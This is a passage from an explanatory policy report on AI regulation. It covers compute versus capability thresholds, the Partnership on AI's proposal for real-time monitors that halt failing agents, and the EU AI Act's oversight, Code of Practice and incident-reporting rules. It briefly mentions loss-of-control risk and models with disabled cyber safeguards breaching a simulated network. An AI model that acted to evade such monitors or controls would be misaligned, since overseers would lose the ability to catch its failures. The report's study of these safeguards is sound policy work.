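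The main argument for capability-based rules is that past records don't include some of the harms AI could cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. Such an attack would be rare and could kill many people, so its absence from a few years of news reports is weak evidence that the risk is low. Capabilities can also change faster than incident records. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, whereas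 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The incident record is therefore a good reason to regulate simple systems as well, but it gives little reason to relax the rules on advanced models. Hoffmann objects to treating capability as a sufficient guide to risk, and she does not ask for those rules to be relaxed.

Computing power may not be a good guide to capability either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how to measure capability in response to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development. The proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

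According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan revealed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. The second stage of training can also improve capabilities a lot. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

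If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. Anthropic's disclosure does not show that the EU's rule already misses such models, because a model below 10^26 operations can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. It also does not show that capability is unrelated to harm. Kaplan questions whether compute predicts capability, and a regulator could meet that objection by testing finished models directly, as Anthropic proposes. Testing would not answer Hoffmann, who questions whether capability predicts harm, because no test of a model would have shown Chicago how many police officers its gunshot alerts would occupy.

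### Detecting failures in AI agents

Hoffmann has also worked on how to stop failures as they happen. She and 12 co-authors wrote *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published in September 2025. AI agents take actions through digital tools, such as booking a flight, instead of only producing content for someone to read, so a mistake can cost money before anyone has checked the output. The paper proposes automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they occur, flag anomalies and either halt the agent or alert a person.

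They argue that the need for such monitoring depends on three factors. The first is the stakes, which are high if an agent handles sensitive financial data or affects someone's health, and low if it summarizes documents or schedules meetings. The second is reversibility. An agent that sends payments, messages or instructions to delete data may take actions that nobody can undo, whereas mistakes in a test environment are easy to correct. The third is affordances, meaning what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and makes long plans can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow, and its errors can build on each other.

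Affordances are close to what most people mean by capabilities, so Partnership on AI's framework calls for more control over more capable agents, other things being equal. Hoffmann's own report, published a month later, plays down the link between capability and harm. Both could be right if capability matters more once a system can act without waiting for approval. Her incident cases cannot settle this because few of them involve such agents.

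Real-time detection is best suited to AI failures. It would help less with integration harm, since a monitor may find nothing unusual to flag when an agent does exactly what its deployer wants. Alerting a person also brings back the problems of human oversight, because the person needs enough time and authority to intervene. A driver who gets control back less than a second before a crash does not have enough time. Hoffmann and her co-authors acknowledge that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. They add that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is already expensive.

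Madhulika Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI and co-wrote the report, defends the investment. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar argues that constraints on an agent only address failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for failures no one predicted. But monitoring requires reliable records of what an agent has done. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership found that the software frameworks companies now use to build agents do not consistently produce such records.

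## Her reading of the EU AI Act and its reporting rules

The EU AI Act requires several remedies from Hoffmann's work on harm, including human oversight, impact assessments and incident reports. Her explanations of the law are mostly accurate, but she overstates one safeguard, and lawmakers have since changed the timetable she gave.

### Risk by use and risk by capability

CSET's *The Finalized EU AI Act* (2024), Hoffmann's account of the adopted law, starts by separating single-purpose from general-purpose AI. A single-purpose system's risk level depends on its use, while a general-purpose AI model's depends on its capabilities.

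The Act sorts single-purpose systems into four levels of risk. Most, such as spam filters, pose minimal risk and have no requirements. If a system generates synthetic content or recognizes emotions, companies must label the content or tell people that the system is in use. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that score people on their social behavior. Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, the level just below that.

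A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy or a vehicle, or if it serves one of 25 listed purposes. These fall into eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Hoffmann adds that a system with a listed purpose must also materially influence a decision to count as high-risk. Software that only copies university applicants' names and addresses into a database would be low-risk, even though admissions are sensitive.

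In her 2023 primer for CSET, Hoffmann uses signature verification to show why it matters how an AI system is used. An error has very different consequences when a driver is renewing a license than when an election office is checking a mail-in ballot. She concludes that even a technically safe system may be wrong for some settings, which is the idea behind what she later called integration harm.

General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because a model that can write code, letters and medical advice has no single use to rank it by. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. Under the final law, every developer of such a model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations,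 and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of registered users.

Hoffmann's later objection to using computing power to predict harm therefore applies to only one part of the Act. The rules on use would cover a system like the one that cut home care in Arkansas, no matter how little computing power it needed, as long as it met the Act's definition of AI.

### Oversight and impact assessments

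Developers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems after release. Most certify their own compliance, since only a few types of system need an outside assessment. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

Hoffmann wrote in 2024 that two competent people must review and confirm any decision based on a high-risk system's output, except in law enforcement and border management. *Article 14*, the official text from the European Commission, applies the two-person rule only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The exception is also narrower than she suggested, because police and border authorities are exempt only where EU or national law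 considers the rule disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, the developer must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The Act does not require two people to approve each decision by a hiring tool or a benefits system. Adding a second reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight, as ETS's handling of the English tests showed.

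The Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. Hoffmann cites this as an example of the assessments she recommends to guard against integration harm. In 2024 she listed the affected sectors as healthcare, education, housing, social services, administration, banking and insurance.

Two of her examples of integration harm would probably fall outside this duty. Starbucks is in none of those sectors, so it would not have had to assess its scheduling software. Chicago's police are a public body, but the law enforcement uses listed in the Act mostly involve judging people or evidence, and a gunshot detector does neither. The remedy Hoffmann wants is therefore required mainly for systems that lawmakers already considered dangerous. Integration harm is often hard to foresee, so a list of dangerous uses is likely to miss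 some of it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. The Commission released the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, to fill this gap. Hoffmann's article for CSET (2025) focuses on the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. When she wrote, these included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

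Developers who sign the Code go through a set process before any major deployment decision, such as a release or a significant update. They begin by identifying risks, and four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They have to consider the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as how often it makes things up) and how much human oversight it will have. For each risk, they write a scenario of how it could lead to harm.

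To analyze the risks, developers draw on scientific literature, incident databases and interviews, and they test the model. Some of these tests measure how much the model helps people who want to do harm. Developers then estimate how likely and severe each risk is and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. They may release the model if every risk is within its limit. Otherwise, they must reduce the risk and repeat the process. After release, they continue to monitor the model and report serious incidents.

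Hoffmann suggests that developers could start from her six mechanisms when modeling how risks materialize. The mechanisms would probably help most with misuse, which has plenty of examples in the AIID. They would help less with integration harm, because developers can't easily foresee what a model will do in a workplace they know nothing about.

She thinks the chapter goes far beyond industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopt it. She cites assessments that found companies almost never defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of those reviewed reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standards as a release date approaches. But each company chooses its own limits, so one with a high tolerance for risk can set loose limits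 and still comply.

Outsiders may not notice if this happens, because the chapter requires developers to publish little, which Hoffmann regrets. They must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market. Even then, they need to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

At the time of Hoffmann's article, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support for the Code. All four signed it that summer, as did Amazon and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Hoffmann points out that Meta must still comply with the Act, and that the Code indicates how much rigor regulators might expect from companies that choose their own methods.

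She also describes the legal benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity". For general-purpose AI models, the Act grants that presumption only to developers who follow harmonized technical standards. Developers can also rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but this gives them weaker protection.

### What counts as a serious incident

Hoffmann's work on AI incidents and her work on the Act overlap in its rules on incident reporting. In her 2023 primer, she argued that testing will never prevent all harm, so developers must also learn from what goes wrong after release. She noted that the Commission intended to track incidents as a share of deployed applications. That figure would help show whether harm is growing faster than use, which cannot be determined from the AIID.

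The draft law she described then defined a serious incident as one that "led to, might have led or might lead to" serious harm. In CSET's terms, this included near-misses and other harm issues as well as harm events. The final definition, in Article 3(49), covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
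- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this further by treating a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale.

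Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide who receives home care, and the system wrongly rejects a woman with a serious illness. If a caseworker notices the error before her care stops, the developer does not have to report it. The earlier draft would have required a report, because the error might have seriously damaged her health.

Now suppose nobody notices, and she goes into debt to pay for a private carer. This harm would probably go unreported too, because financial loss is not itself on the list and one wrong decision is not a large-scale breach of rights. The developer would have to report it if she ended up in the hospital, or if the system turned out to be rejecting applicants from certain neighborhoods across the country.

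The Act's approach to causation is closer to the CSET framework's than its wording suggests. CSET requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm, while the Act also accepts an indirect one. But the test in the Commission's draft is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident, which is much the same test Hoffmann and Frase use. The draft's examples of an indirect link include a doctor making a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan.

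The two differ more over integration harm, which comes from a system that performs as intended. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Read literally, it would not require a report of integration harm, however many people were affected. Officials may read it less strictly, since the draft's own examples include recruitment tools that discriminate, and such a tool may be doing what it learned from past hiring decisions.

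Developers report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Article 73 gives them at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. Developers must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

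Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until November 7. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. The large-scale test comes from the draft, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation.

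### The case for mandatory reporting

Hoffmann argued in October 2025 that policymakers should prioritize mandatory incident reporting, mainly because it would produce details about the AI systems involved that press reports usually lack. She had this problem herself with the sampled incidents that could have been either harm by design or misuse.

Mandatory reporting might not have resolved many of those cases, since people who build a tool for fraud are unlikely to report it. It would help more with failures in systems that legitimate organizations run. In Arkansas, for instance, only a lawsuit revealed the errors in the home care software. Even there, a duty to report would have worked only if the agency or the vendor had taken the complaints seriously enough to look for a fault.

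Researchers would also need access to the reports. In 2023, Hoffmann listed access among the details lawmakers had yet to settle. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents but does not provide for publishing the reports. Regulators could have much better data than the AIID while researchers continue to depend on the press.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a broader system for the United States. Frase had co-written the CSET framework with Hoffmann. Under their plan, companies would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, and individuals and organizations could report others voluntarily under official guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdog groups could use a citizen channel.

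Dixon and Frase based the plan on the experience of other sectors. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved away from relying on voluntary standards and made reporting mandatory in selected areas. Transportation has boards that investigate the root causes of accidents, and Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to do the same for AI.

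The EU's narrow definition of a serious incident is easier to defend as one part of such a system. If developers had to report everything that might lead to harm, authorities could receive more reports than they could use. The Commission's draft gives a similar reason for limiting reports about fundamental rights. A voluntary channel could collect near-misses without this burden, though the healthcare example suggests that many would go unreported.

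The Act gives citizens something like a reporting channel, because national authorities handle complaints from the public. The woman who went into debt could complain to them, but only if she knew an AI system was involved in the decision.

### Her forecasts and the 2026 amendments

In August 2024, Hoffmann predicted that the Act would probably have no visible effect before 2026. She noted that European standards bodies were not expected to finish the technical standards before 2027. She warned that limited budgets would make it hard to attract qualified staff. The AI Office had 140 employees and €46.5 million for more than 100 tasks, and she expected national authorities to have far less.

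In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, which supports her concern. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. This fits her warning about capacity, but the explanation does not mention money, so it doesn't show that budgets caused the delays.

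A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended timetable, which differs from the one Hoffmann gave for high-risk AI systems:

| Rules | Start date in Hoffmann's 2024 account | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but existing content generators had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output |
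| High-risk systems with a listed use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Hoffmann predicted that the Act would have little effect before 2026, and she was right about most of it. The main exception was general-purpose AI. By the end of 2025, the rules for it had taken effect and leading developers had signed the Code. The transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, urged its members to check promptly whether their systems were covered. The high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's requirements, are still a year away.

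The delay leaves a gap in incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates the start of the duty to August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A developer can hardly owe a report on a high-risk AI system before those rules apply, so the duty may have little practical effect until then.

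The postponement came after a wider change in European policy. *Out of Balance* (2025), a March op-ed by Hoffmann and Owen Daniels, is about the EU's evolving role in global AI policy and the possible consequences of its shifting stance on regulation. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the EU had to balance its ambitions for innovation with regulatory oversight, and called for much more investment.

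The 2026 amendments loosened the Act, but they also added the kind of ban Hoffmann had suggested for harm by design, such as nudify apps. The new rule prohibits companies from offering AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the developer has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make such material.

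The ban therefore covers misuse as well as harm by design. If an app lacks adequate safeguards and reliably produces such images, a regulator does not have to prove what its developer intended.
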